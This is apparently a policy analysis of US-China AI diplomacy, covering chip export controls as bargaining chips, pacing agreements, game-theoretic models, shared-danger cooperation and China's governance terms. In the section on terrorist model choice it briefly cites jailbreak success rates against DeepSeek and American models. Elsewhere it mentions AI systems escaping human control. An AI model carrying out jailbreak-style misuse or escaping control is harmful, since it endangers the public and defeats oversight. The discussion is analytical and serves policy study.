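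Chinese reactions to Amodei's September essay fit Goldstein and Salib's premise. In Global Times' *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua said American companies all want others to slow down "while they keep running". Amodei's wish for a large lead made him easy for a state newspaper to criticize. Ma's comment is weaker evidence of what Chinese leaders would accept in private.

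A mutual slowdown could limit either how fast both countries advance or how capable their AI becomes. A shared speed limit would keep China about eight months behind. Under a shared ceiling on capability, American companies would stop when they reached it and Chinese companies would catch up. That might take eight months, or longer if Chinese laboratories depend on new American models to learn from, as ChinaTalk argues. Only the ceiling meets Goldstein and Salib's condition, unless the speed limit is temporary. But a ceiling would require the United States to give up its lead before it supplied China with any chips.

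### Why a promise costs more when it succeeds

The theory of such offers goes back to 1971, when the political scientist David Baldwin objected in *The Power of Positive Sanctions* that his colleagues wrote almost entirely about punishment. He defined a positive sanction as an actual or promised reward and a negative one as an actual or threatened punishment. Whether something counts as a reward or a punishment depends on what the other side expected when the attempt to influence it began, so a $100 bonus isn't a reward to an employee who expected $200.

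One of Baldwin's examples resembles the throttling proposal. A man in a boat offers to stop tipping it if his companion rows. The offer is worth something only if the man is already tipping the boat, and Baldwin says the punishment in this case prepares the way for a promise. Similarly, an offer to lift existing chip controls is a reward if Chinese leaders expect the controls to stay. If they expect Trump to loosen them anyway, the offer is worth nothing, and making it conditional on pacing may even look like a threat.

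Baldwin's best-known point is that a successful threat costs less than a successful promise, because only the promise has to be carried out. Suppose that carrying out either one would cost $10 billion. If each has a 90 per cent chance of working, the threat costs $1 billion on average and the promise $9 billion. If each has a 10 per cent chance, the threat costs $9 billion and the promise $1 billion. Baldwin infers that governments have more reason to use promises when success is unlikely, as it often is between hostile states.

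A pacing agreement with China is a hard case. But promising a reward is cheap in hard cases only because the promise seldom works and the reward seldom has to be paid. The argument therefore compares the cost of trying each method, not their chances of success. Baldwin thought research had yet to establish when rewards work better than punishments. The chip controls also differ from the threats he considered cheap, because they are already in force and American companies lose sales whether or not China changes its conduct.

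He also thought that threats tend to produce fear and resistance and make the other side less willing to cooperate on other issues and in later years, while rewards tend to do the reverse. He offered these as hypotheses, and many came from research on individuals rather than governments. If they hold for China, a bargain backed by throttling would improve relations less than an offer alone. However, China has been under American chip controls since 2022, so much of the resentment that throttling would cause already exists.

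Hidden information makes it harder to decide how much to offer. In *Threats and Promises*, the economists Jonathan Eaton and Maxim Engers studied attempts to influence other countries' conduct, mainly over environmental harm. They found that threats and promises could both in principle lead to an efficient result if everyone knew everyone else's costs and benefits, but that either method can be costly when the parties lack this information. Washington does not know how much Chinese leaders would give up to avoid a catastrophe, and those leaders have a reason to conceal it, because China can ask for more if it seems unworried.

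An offer between rivals is most likely to work when it is made in exchange for something specific and each side can see whether the other has delivered. An agreement to stop training models above a stated amount of compute would meet these conditions better than a promise to develop AI responsibly. Offers can also be used to change a rival's politics over many years by strengthening people who profit from good relations. This approach needs no precise demand, but it is probably too slow for a technology that may become dangerous in 2027.

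### Who should pay first?

If the United States loosens its export controls first, China can take the benefit and keep racing, and if China slows down first, it has to trust the United States to loosen them afterwards. A natural remedy is to divide the exchange into small steps, so that neither side has ever given much more than the other. For example, the United States could grant another quarter of chip licences after each quarter of verified Chinese restraint, while keeping to the same limits itself.

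Suppose, using invented numbers, that each quarter China gains 3 from the agreement's benefits and loses 2 by slowing down, for a net gain of 1. If it cheats, the United States takes two quarters to notice and then withdraws the benefits. Compared with complying, China is 4 better off over those two quarters but 1 worse off in every quarter after that. Cheating therefore leaves China better off overall unless the agreement would have lasted at least four more quarters after the discovery.

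Suppose the United States also responds to a breach with throttling, which makes China lose another 3 a quarter. China then loses 4 in each quarter after discovery, so a single quarter cancels the gain from cheating. This is the strongest argument for holding coercion in reserve, because it allows a modest reward to support a demanding agreement. But the result depends on the United States discovering the breach within two quarters. If discovery took two years, China would gain 16 by cheating, and even with throttling the agreement would need to last another year to cancel that gain. Verification is therefore as important to a bargain as the size of the reward.

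China would also need a remedy if the United States broke the agreement. It could resume racing, but if American companies had been cheating for some time, it would start from further behind.

### Chips

Washington has already traded chip access, but for money. *A Strategy of Extraction* (Bauerle Danzman, 2026) reports that in August 2025 the Trump administration let Nvidia and AMD resume selling certain AI chips to China in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. In December the administration agreed to allow sales of the better H200 for a 25 per cent share, according to FDD's *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips* (2025). *Don’t Panic Yet Over AI Chip Sales to China* (Phillips-Robins, 2025) notes that Trump seemed to have won nothing from China itself.

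These sales make a later bargain harder, as Baldwin's theory predicts. In early 2025, offering H200s in return for limits on AI might have counted as a reward. Now that licences exist, demanding that China earn them by slowing down would be a threat to take something away.

Selling chips to China would shorten the United States' lead by a number of months that can be roughly estimated and depends mostly on how many chips are sold. According to ChinaTalk's *The Lithography Lever*, China in October 2026 had AI chips at home equal to about 1 million of Nvidia's H100s and could reach almost another million through data centres abroad, while the United States had more than 30 million. *Why the US Wants an AI Deal With China*, from the newsletter Tech Trenches, cites a Reuters report that by May the US Commerce Department had cleared around ten Chinese firms to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, or about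 750,000 in all. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* mentions reported orders for more than 2 million.

The table below treats an H200 as equal to an H100, which is roughly right for raw computing speed. It also assumes, in line with IFP's estimate, that each doubling of the American advantage adds about three and a quarter months of lead before accounting for distillation.

| H200s delivered | Compute China can reach, in H100s | American advantage | Lead lost |
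|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 million | 15 to 1 | None |
| 750,000 | 2.75 million | 11 to 1 | About 1.5 months |
| 2 million | 4 million | 7.5 to 1 | About 3 months |

If the United States managed to stop China from renting compute abroad, China would start with the equivalent of 1 million H200s, and selling it 2 million more would triple its supply. The sale would then shorten the US lead by about five months. Tighter controls make the chips more attractive to China, but they also mean the United States would lose more of its lead by selling them.

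AI Frontiers proposes to limit what the United States gives up by pegging the quality of exported chips to what China can make itself, so that it keeps a fixed American advantage in compute. This is a sensible way to run a chip trade, but it has a drawback as an incentive for pacing, because it would guarantee China second place, which Goldstein and Salib say China will not accept.

The benefit also has to reach those who would lose by slowing down. In China these include AI companies and the local governments that look to them for growth and prestige. Local officials have evaded central rules before. During the air pollution campaign that began in 2013, some in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions until Beijing sent its own inspectors. A payment to the central government would give a city little reason to stop shielding the AI companies it depends on. Separate chip licences for each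 company would work better in this respect, since a company that broke the limits would lose its own supply.

### A ceiling on controls, a share of the gains and an equal say

The United States could instead promise not to add new controls. A loose precedent is the October 2025 trade summarised in TBPN Digest's *Former NSC official Chris McGuire on the US-China tech freeze* (2025), in which Washington suspended a rule on subsidiaries of blacklisted Chinese companies while Beijing paused restrictions on rare earths. China made concessions on minerals in that trade, but did not agree to limits on AI.

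The most valuable control that Washington has not yet fully used is on immersion lithography machines, which print the fine circuits on chips. *The Lithography Lever* reports that China imported about 90 of them a year in 2024 and 2025, nearly two-thirds of the immersion machines that the Dutch manufacturer ASML exported. At that rate, China could nearly match or even match the United States in AI chipmaking within a decade. The MATCH Act, a bill in Congress, would restrict both the machines and their servicing.

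If the United States promised to leave this trade alone, it would give up almost nothing in the first year but perhaps lose most of its compute advantage by the mid-2030s. A one-year promise, renewed only while China kept to the limits, would reduce that risk. The United States could end it after a breach, though it could not get back the machines already delivered. China would value the promise only if it thought the new controls were likely, so the bill may help American negotiators even if it never passes.

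Money is another possible incentive. The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, set a precedent with its fund for poorer countries. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a scenario in which a US company builds a system that can do almost all remote work. China threatens war if American development continues, and the two governments agree on monitoring, mostly of the United States. In this scenario, China might also receive the previous generation of American models or a direct payment funded by American economic growth.

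The payment would be harder to get through Congress, but the older models might be worth little to China. Chinese laboratories are only six or seven months behind by ChinaTalk's estimate, so they would learn little from a model that old. Older models would be a real reward only if the gap became much wider. The United States could limit its own risk by letting Chinese customers use the models on American servers, where it could cut them off, instead of handing over the weights.

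Equal standing would require no transfer of chips or money. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a full draft treaty under which the United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council that governs the agreement. Other states could join the council later. The United States and China could each gather their own evidence that the other is complying.

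The United States would lose freedom of action and some secrecy, since Chinese officials would have a say in rules that bind American companies and a right to check on them. American allies would also have to accept rules that they had no role in governing at first. Equal standing addresses China's complaint about being kept permanently in second place more directly than a supply of older chips does. But a two-country council would fit neither Beijing's preference for the United Nations nor Trump's dislike of global rules.

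### Would paying invite extortion?

A country that is rewarded for holding back has a reason to look more reckless than it is. China might start a dangerous project to win concessions for cancelling it, or demand new concessions each time an agreement came up for renewal. If McGuire is right about Chinese bad faith, the United States would also be rewarding promises that China wouldn't keep.

Rewarding China in stages, as inspectors confirm its restraint, answers McGuire's point better than it answers the worry about new demands. The United States can partly protect itself by rewarding only steps that require China to give something up. Rewarding China for an incident hotline or for keeping nuclear weapons under human control would be wasteful and would teach Chinese leaders to ask for more. Pacing would require China to give up a lot, and the United States would slow down too, so most people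 would see the arrangement as a trade rather than a ransom.

Even a good trade may make a president look weak. Baldwin observed that people associate punishment with courage and honour, and recalled how "unthinkable" it was for President Lyndon Johnson to offer to buy back the Pueblo, an American ship that North Korea had seized. A president who gave chips to China would face the same reaction. This may explain why Goldstein and Salib's mixture of threat and reward has a better chance in Washington than a reward alone.

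### Chips that nobody can take back

The United States has no practical way to recover a chip once it is in a Chinese data centre. Phillips-Robins would therefore limit the numbers and use each shipment as leverage. He points to the administration's sales to the Middle East, where a big announcement was followed by gradual exports. If China cheated, it would lose future shipments but keep the chips it had, which would lose value as better ones appeared. This reply is convincing for sales of tens of thousands of chips, but much less so for 2 million, which would be enough to train competitive models for years.

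Rented compute avoids the problem, because a company that rents chips in a foreign data centre loses them when the operator closes its account. In November the Commerce Department capped the compute that Chinese firms can rent abroad. ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* raises the possibility that the business will move to northern Virginia, because the cap does not apply inside the United States. McGuire wants to close such gaps. An advocate of a bargain could see this one as an opportunity, since chips rented in the United States are a benefit that Washington could quickly withdraw.

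The November rule also means that the United States has already applied some of the throttling that Goldstein and Salib discussed in October or, in Baldwin's terms, has started to tip the boat. Whether it can now win concessions by offering restraint depends on whether Beijing believes the controls will last. ChinaTalk's guests discussed whether China would keep betting that it could persuade Trump to loosen them, as it had before. If Beijing expects that to work, its negotiators have no reason to accept limits on frontier AI in return for looser controls, which they might get in exchange for soybean purchases.

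### Can the next president cancel it?

China has reason to doubt any American promise that depends on Congress or must last beyond an election. GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate* expected lawmakers to attach further export controls to the annual defence bill, with a vote likely in December 2026. A scandal over Nvidia chips suspected of reaching China had strengthened the hawks in Trump's administration, and Democrats were about to take control of both houses of Congress. GZERO Media thinks that Trump and his successor will both struggle to combine controls with warm relations, and that the argument over chips will continue into the 2028 presidential campaign.

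If Chinese leaders doubted that the bargain would last, their conduct would change well before the election. In the invented example, without the threat of throttling, China starts to gain from cheating when fewer than six quarters remain. If its leaders expected the bargain to end when Trump leaves office on 20 January 2029, that point would come in July 2027. The threat of throttling would delay it until April 2028, or later if they expected the next president to continue the throttling.

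Small, frequent exchanges again help, because if the United States cancels the agreement, China loses only the next instalment and not a benefit it expected after years of restraint. Congress could also write the terms into law, which would be more secure than a president's promise, although the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 even though the Senate had approved it. The most durable bargain is probably one that American companies and voters want to keep for their own reasons, such as access to the Chinese market or fear of an AI accident.

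A vague American policy would be a problem even without a change of president. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, contrasts a transactional approach to China with robust enforcement of the controls, and predicts something in between. A half-enforced control is a poor thing to trade, because China can get round part of it without making any concession and can never be sure how much relief the United States is offering.

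### Does China want what is on offer?

In September 2025 the Chinese internet regulator again told companies not to buy Nvidia chips, according to ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans*. When Washington approved sales of the H200, The National Interest's *Washington’s Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China’s Growing Strength* (2025) argued that the United States was getting little in return for chips China did not want. Tech Trenches reports that Beijing later told firms to pause their H200 orders and steered them towards Chinese chips, while some local governments subsidised data centres that switched.

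Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future*, which discusses earlier sales of a weaker chip, explains why. The Trump administration hoped to keep China dependent on American technology, but the controls that began in October 2022 had already greatly strengthened China's drive for self-reliance. A government that has been cut off once places less value on a supply that a rival can cut off again. This is a problem for any bargain, because the ability to cut off supply makes rented compute or slow shipments safe for the United States but also makes them unattractive to Beijing.

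China still has a use for American hardware. GZERO Media notes that China smuggles American chips because it needs them, and the reported orders for 2 million H200s came from Chinese companies. Those companies want chips now, even though their government wants an industry that no foreigner can shut down. Tech Trenches reports that before the September summit, Beijing was asking for looser export controls and had separately sought relief on high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need in large amounts. Memory would help Huawei make more of its own chips. Offering it might therefore win more restraint from China than offering finished Nvidia processors, but it would also help China sooner reach the point where it no longer needs anything the United States can withhold.

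How much this matters depends on how long the bargain must last. According to Phillips-Robins, Huawei does not expect to produce a chip as good as the H200 until late 2027, so American chips should remain useful to China through the months when Amodei fears his swarm could appear. A ten-year pacing agreement would need a reward that keeps its value as Chinese industry improves, and equal standing is the only one of these offers that clearly does.

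## The view that cooperation should start from shared dangers

Kyle Chan of Brookings thinks the United States and China can reduce some of the dangers of AI without either one threatening the other or offering it incentives. He argues this in Hass and Chan's *Can the US and China cooperate on AI?*, a written interview that Brookings published before Trump's trip to Beijing in May 2026. Terrorists and criminals could use AI models to attack critical infrastructure or develop biological weapons, and both countries are possible targets. China would protect itself by helping to stop them, so the United States doesn't need to offer it anything in return. Chan says such cooperation "does not require broad trust, strategic alignment, or compromise on national interests".

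### What the two governments would share

Chan proposes non-binding guidelines for releasing frontier models, including common definitions of high-risk uses and guardrails to keep the models from helping with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons. He also proposes that the governments share limited information about attempts to misuse AI, and set up an emergency line, which they have since agreed to do. He did not expect either side to accept binding limits on military AI.

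Some of his colleagues at Brookings ask for less. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) propose regular meetings at which technical experts from government agencies compare how they assess and reduce a few risks. These are cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and unreliable models that could damage critical infrastructure. Each government would decide on its own testing and restraint regardless of what the other did, rather than negotiate over them, an approach that Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calls "parallel". MacCarthy and Schonander think it is too early for the limits on capability that McGuire wants, or even for the red lines that Paul Triolo suggests. Their model is the Lima statement on nuclear weapons. As they read it, each country already had its own reasons to keep humans in charge of those weapons, and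 the two negotiated only the time and place of the announcement.

Like McGuire, they would keep export controls out of the talks, so a supporter of much tighter controls could still back the agenda. They would also leave out Chinese access to the strongest American models and any pressure on China to stop releasing open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and modify.

The fullest discussion of what to disclose is in *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (Knight and Singer, 2026), a Foreign Affairs article which argues that the two governments should share how they look for dangers but not what they find. One example is a laboratory study that measures whether people with an AI model's help can make a dangerous compound faster than people using only published literature. Officials could compare rules for laboratory security and harmless substitutes for the compound,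 but would not reveal which prompts got the model to help. They could also discuss filters that screen a model's answers, but not methods that require access to the model's inner workings.

Chan's plan to share information about misuse partly breaks this rule, because he would include examples of prompts and outputs. A prompt that got one model to help with a pathogen is useful both to a company trying to block it and to anyone who wants to try it on another model. The governments could avoid most of this problem by sharing only what the attackers seemed to want and what sort of group they belonged to, though companies would learn less.

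### A terrorist's choice of model

Chan worries about "safety arbitrage", in which attackers look for the least restrictive model in either country. Knight and Singer cite US government research in which standard jailbreaks (techniques for getting round a model's safety controls) drew harmful responses from DeepSeek's models 94 per cent of the time, against 8 per cent for comparable American models. These results come from test requests, not real attacks, but they illustrate the concern.

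Suppose a terrorist group is equally likely to attack either country, can succeed only with a model's help, and uses whichever model is easier to jailbreak. A successful attack does 100 units of damage to the victim. The group gets help from the Chinese model 94 per cent of the time, so the expected damage to each country is 47. If American companies cut the rate for their model from 8 per cent to 1, nothing changes, because the group wasn't using an American model. If Chinese companies cut the rate for theirs to 8 per cent, the expected damage falls to 4 in both countries.

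Good safeguards also cost each country, say, 5. The table assumes that unguarded American and Chinese models would be equally easy to jailbreak.

| | China guards its models | China does not |
|---|---|---|
| The United States guards its models | Each loses 9 | The United States loses 52, China 47 |
| The United States does not | The United States loses 47, China 52 | Each loses 47 |

A country that guards its models alone wastes 5, but if the other does the same, it is 38 better off than if neither had. Each government therefore needs very little trust in the other, and should pay for safeguards if it sees more than about a 12 per cent chance that the other will. Cheating would also leave a country worse off, since secretly dropping the safeguards it had promised would save it 5 but expose it to another 43 in expected losses from attacks. This partly answers the doubts of top US officials,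 reported in the Los Angeles Times' *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi's visit to Washington* (2026), that anyone could enforce or verify an agreement with China. The same reasoning explains why the United States might give China testing methods for free.

The example applies less well to open-weight models, and nearly all Chinese models are open. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that users can modify such a model without the developer's knowledge, so the original safeguards are hard to keep in place. If the only reliable safeguard were to withhold the model, Chinese companies would lose a large part of their business strategy. In the example, once safeguards cost China more than 43, it would do better without them even if it were certain that the United States would adopt its own. Nobody can recall models that people have already downloaded, and terrorists could also turn to a third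 country's model.

MacCarthy and Schonander want experts from both countries to work on securing open models, but not on whether to release them. That is reasonable if open models can be secured. If they can't, the talks would leave out restrictions on release, the measure that would do most to stop a terrorist. The United States is in a weak position to demand such restrictions anyway, since the Trump administration encourages American open models.

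Shared danger is also a weaker argument for cooperating on the defence of computer networks. Anthropic's Project Glasswing helps about 150 organisations in 15 countries protect themselves against attacks that Mythos has made possible, but none of them is Chinese, and Amodei refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to the model. Both countries gain when somebody repairs a flaw in software they both use, but American intelligence agencies may want to exploit a flaw in a Chinese government network.

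Warnings about accidents raise a similar difficulty. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a student prize essay, calls a notification channel "self-enforcing" because both countries are vulnerable. The channel probably would be self-enforcing for attacks by outsiders. But a government whose own AI system has escaped can avoid embarrassment by staying silent, while the other country suffers some of the damage.

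### Limits on capability

The incentives are different when each government must decide whether to hold back its most capable AI. Suppose both score 0 if they both hold back, and each loses 10 points, in money and tension, if they both race. If only one races, it gains 20 points and the other loses 30. Whatever the other government does, a country is 20 points better off racing than holding back. Complete trust doesn't change this, because a government certain that its rival would hold back would still gain by racing. Better safeguards on Chinese models protect Americans, but a pause in Chinese development gives American companies a chance to pull further ahead.

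Fear of a catastrophe can change this. Suppose both governments believe that any race, even by one country alone, will cost each of them another 25. Racing alone is then worth −5, less than joint restraint. But a country that holds back while the other races loses 55, compared with 35 if it races too. A government therefore does better by holding back only if it is more than 80 per cent sure that the other will do the same. With safeguards, 12 per cent was enough. So a sincere fear of AI isn't sufficient for an agreement on pacing, which would also need verification or some other reason for each government to trust that the other will hold back.

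Bessent has publicly made the American side of this argument. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank in Washington, quotes him as saying on 8 September, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

### Where American and Chinese documents agree

To start from shared dangers, the two governments need to know which dangers they both recognise. The most systematic comparison is Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues' *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025). In April 2024 the researchers collected 30 Chinese and 14 American documents, including regulations, technical standards, company white papers and reports that accompanied new models. They left out international declarations because they wanted to see how each country described its priorities to people at home.

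Researchers fluent in both languages read the documents line by line in the original and picked out 430 passages, 241 Chinese and 189 American. They labelled each passage by the risk or governance method it discussed, using a list adapted from Georgetown University, and compared the two countries on each topic. Overlap was "strong" if most or all of the material agreed, "moderate" if it partly agreed but had important differences, and "weak" if most of it showed different understandings or priorities. Two authors graded each topic separately and settled disagreements by discussion.

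| Overlap | Risks | Methods of governance |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little information for users; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; consulting companies, experts and the public |
| Moderate | Failure in unusual conditions; bias; systems that nobody can explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | New institutions and rules; technical measures such as watermarks; testing, including simulated attacks; outside audits; licensing or registration |
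| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure; controls on data and compute; legal liability; pilot schemes |

The strong agreement is mostly about ordinary product quality. On the dangers that concern Chan, the two countries used similar words for somewhat different things. Biden's 2023 executive order on AI focused on how much a model would help someone build a weapon beyond what they could already do with the internet. In its test, a Chinese state-linked institute put hazardous chemicals under "content security", alongside gambling and pornography. One draft of a Chinese safety standard mentioned chemical and biological weapons, but a later draft left them out. The two countries agreed more on preventing the theft of model weights.

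Siddiqui and colleagues recommend four sets of talks:

- The governments would discuss testing for capabilities that threaten national security, and how to keep advanced AI from terrorists and other non-state groups.
- Standards bodies would work on the reliability of commercial products.
- Industry groups that label AI-generated content would bring in Chinese companies or set up separate discussions with them.
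- Unofficial meetings of experts would take up newer ideas, such as registering models above a certain amount of compute and using AI to test other AI.

They found only moderate overlap on the topic they assign to governments, so they evidently chose it partly for its importance. They also say that common ground does not show where dialogue would be most valuable. Talks may be easy but add little where both countries already have similar rules.

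The study also includes no formal measure of how consistently the researchers labelled the passages, so it is hard to know whether another team would have reached the same grades. The documents show what governments and companies wrote, but not what they enforced or what Chinese leaders believed. Of the 189 American passages, 161 came from the executive branch, many of them from Biden's order, which Trump has since rescinded. Nearly half the Chinese passages came from companies. The study therefore partly compares the Biden White House with firms such as Alibaba and Tencent.

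It is also out of date. Knight and Singer report that an official Chinese framework of September 2025 discusses chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and AI that replicates beyond human control. China has therefore probably moved toward greater overlap on dangerous capabilities, though the revocation of Biden's order makes the American position harder to judge.

### When safety research makes AI more capable

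Even a topic that worries both governments can be risky to discuss. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), a commentary by Karson Elmgren, warns that many safety techniques also improve AI. A test of whether a model can carry out cyberattacks can also help train a model to do so. Training on human ratings can make a model follow American values or Communist Party ideology. Research into how models work internally has in a few cases led to more efficient designs, which would be especially useful to Chinese companies short of chips. Elmgren concedes that Chinese researchers will probably discover most of this anyway, but thinks a delay of even a few months could matter.

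He therefore prefers less technical subjects, such as risk management and incident reporting. The United States might learn from China about incident reporting, since all three of the Chinese AI regulations he considered required some form of it. MacCarthy and Schonander would also include methods for aligning models and for keeping them inside secure environments. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) suggests judging each such proposal by whether the work would advance dangerous capabilities, reveal sensitive information or create opportunities for harm. Reporting procedures do well on all three counts, but alignment methods do worse on at least the first, because making a model more obedient usually makes it more useful.

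Making AI safer may also encourage people to use it in more dangerous settings. If the Chinese military trusted its AI systems more, it might use them for more tasks, and a system that was only somewhat safer could still start a crisis. This is a good reason to begin with safeguards against terrorists, because they do little to help an army.

### Do small steps lead to larger ones?

Many supporters of modest talks hope the talks will lead to broader cooperation. Melanie Sisson of Brookings told VOA that even a modest agreement could be a foundation for later cooperation (*US, China plan AI incident channel*). The Center for American Progress lists steps that start with an "AI red phone" and later include defining the kind of threat that would make both countries slow down.

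Elmgren supports this hope with the history of permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone without the right code from using a nuclear weapon. During the Cold War the United States shared the technology with the Soviet Union to reduce the risk of an accidental or unauthorised launch. Elmgren says that earlier contact between experts helped make this possible. The lack of such contact hindered sharing with China and Pakistan, even though circumstances otherwise tended to favour it. He concludes that Americans should get to know Chinese AI experts now, before needing their help.

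Three countries are a small sample, and they differed in other ways besides contact. American officials also feared that better locks would lead Pakistan to keep its weapons at higher readiness. Contact may itself result from good relations. In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, Hecker (2026) recalls that scientific cooperation with China, including civil nuclear work, followed the political opening of the early 1970s.

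American and Chinese experts have already met unofficially to discuss AI. R. David Edelman, who is featured in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), has taken part in such talks on AI and national security for seven years. If Elmgren is right, these contacts should make it easier to share safeguards when both governments want to. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) likewise want Washington and Beijing to get into the habit of talking before an emergency.

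McGuire is less hopeful and thinks the September summit may already have come close to the limit of what the relationship allows. The example of the nuclear locks is consistent with his view. A lock on a Soviet warhead made Americans safer without requiring either country to give up a weapon, much as a safeguard on a Chinese model would. The example is evidence that contact can lead to shared safeguards between bitter rivals, but not that shared safeguards lead to limits on capability. McGuire may therefore be right about pacing but too pessimistic about cooperation on testing methods and terrorism.

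Small steps could still make an agreement on pacing a little easier. Two governments need to measure danger in the same way before they can agree on a level at which to slow down, and technical talks could give them a common test. But that test won't make either government 80 per cent sure that the other has no secret project.

Cooperation can also shrink while the shared danger remains. In 2016 China and the United States jointly opened a centre for nuclear security outside Beijing. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI 2026) says strategic competition has since derailed the official work, although experts from both countries met there again in July 2026. The danger of nuclear theft remained, but it was evidently not enough to keep the officials talking. Knight and Singer want to protect the AI talks from changes in the wider relationship, which will be hard while the same officials also negotiate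 over tariffs.

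## The Chinese government's terms

Chinese officials agree that AI endangers every country and conclude that every country should have a say in the rules. At the World Economic Forum in 2025, Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang warned that reckless competition in AI would lead to a "gray rhino", a large and obvious danger that people ignore. He said China was ready to discuss robust rules under the United Nations. The quotation comes from *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo by MIRI, an American research institute that wants a global halt to superintelligence. MIRI collects such statements to show that China is willing to cooperate, so the selection is favourable.

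Beijing argues, roughly, that the UN should write the rules for AI because it is the only body in which all the affected governments have a seat. In its view, an AI system that escapes from a laboratory in California or Hangzhou can do damage in Nairobi or Jakarta, where nobody had a say in building it, and if two countries or three companies write the rules, everyone else has little reason to follow them. Beijing also argues that a country that already has the best chips should not get to decide, in the name of safety, who else may have them.

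There is also a self-interested reason to include poorer countries. Li Yan heads the technology and cybersecurity institute at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank with ties to the Ministry of State Security. In *中美AI博弈｜從斷鏈走向智能向善 為何需建立安全紅線？*, Li (李) says China and the United States should help developing countries with compute and training under the UN. Otherwise, she warns, places with weak rules could endanger everybody. This partly answers the worry that, under purely bilateral safeguards, terrorists could turn to a third country's model.

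The foreign ministry's formula for relations with Washington is "respect, fairness, and reciprocity", as quoted in Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). According to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University said in May that reciprocity on AI would mean each side telling the other about safety incidents and testing methods, but that China would not accept "being folded passively" into American rules for assessing risk.

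### From a list of principles to an organisation in Shanghai

Xi set out most of this position in the Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023. Its short list of principles includes opposition to exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' AI and support for discussing an international AI institution within the UN. The Global AI Governance Action Plan, which China released at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, added practical work on computing infrastructure, technical standards and risk testing. China also proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) at the conference.

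Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026. The Straits Times' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body* lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries. These add up to 28, so at most one other founder is from Europe, the Americas or Oceania. Reports of the signing do not mention the United States or any EU member.

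Washington has its own grouping, Pax Silica, which coordinates AI supply chains among countries including Japan, Britain, Australia and India. George Chen, a consultant with The Asia Group, sees WAICO as China's answer to Pax Silica, according to Ng and Chan's *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world* (2026). WAICO may still gain members, as Singapore was considering an invitation by September, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

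The new organisation appears to have few powers. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes an independent intergovernmental body that will promote cooperation and help make AI "beneficial, safe and fair". The description mentions no power to inspect a laboratory or make a company stop training a model. China itself has made more concrete offers so far. Xi promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, and promised 30 countries access to an AI tool for weather warnings.

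WAICO also fits poorly with the demand for UN leadership. It is not a UN body, and its founders make up 15 per cent of the UN's members. Chinese officials can reply that it supports the UN's work, and they have some backing from Secretary-General António Guterres. He attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of the 2023 Initiative, according to KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). But the Chinese government has built its own organisation in Shanghai, so it evidently does not think that all AI cooperation has to go through the UN.

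Xi also wants governance to be "consensus-based", a phrase he repeated at the BRICS summit in New Delhi in September. Thorbecke, in *AI armageddon looks different from China*, takes this to mean that the United States should not decide the rules alone. If it meant that every government had to agree, binding limits would be close to impossible. If each of the UN's 193 members independently had a 99 per cent chance of accepting a text, the chance of all of them accepting it would be only about 14 per cent, compared with 98 per cent for two countries. Real governments influence one another, and diplomats can often get round an objection by making the wording vaguer, but a rule on when a company must stop training has to be precise.

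### Why Beijing read Amodei's essay as containment

China reacted to Amodei's September essay within days. Global Times called his proposal a "Cold War playbook" and said the real aim was to hold back Chinese AI and shut China out of global governance. Guo Jiakun of the foreign ministry said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" served nobody's interests. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* also quotes a China Daily editorial, which compared the agreement among Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk to a club that had drafted its membership rules before announcing the guest list. It added that "a global AI-safety framework that excludes China is not quite global".

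China Daily has a point about the order of events. Amodei's plan brings in authoritarian governments only at its third step, so even if the steps overlap, China would probably be discussing rules that others had written. That is the arrangement Cai had said in May that China would not accept. (WAICO's founders, of course, also agreed on a text first and are now inviting others.)

The chip controls do more damage to the proposal than the order of the steps. If every company slowed down and nothing else changed, China would lose its chance to catch up quickly and the United States would lose its chance to pull away. But chip controls hurt China immediately, whether or not any American company slows down, while American restraint is a promise that a new chief executive or president could withdraw. CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* quotes Amodei as saying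 that the lead would give democracies "the breathing room we need in order to pace effectively". A Chinese official would conclude that the plan works only if China stays behind.

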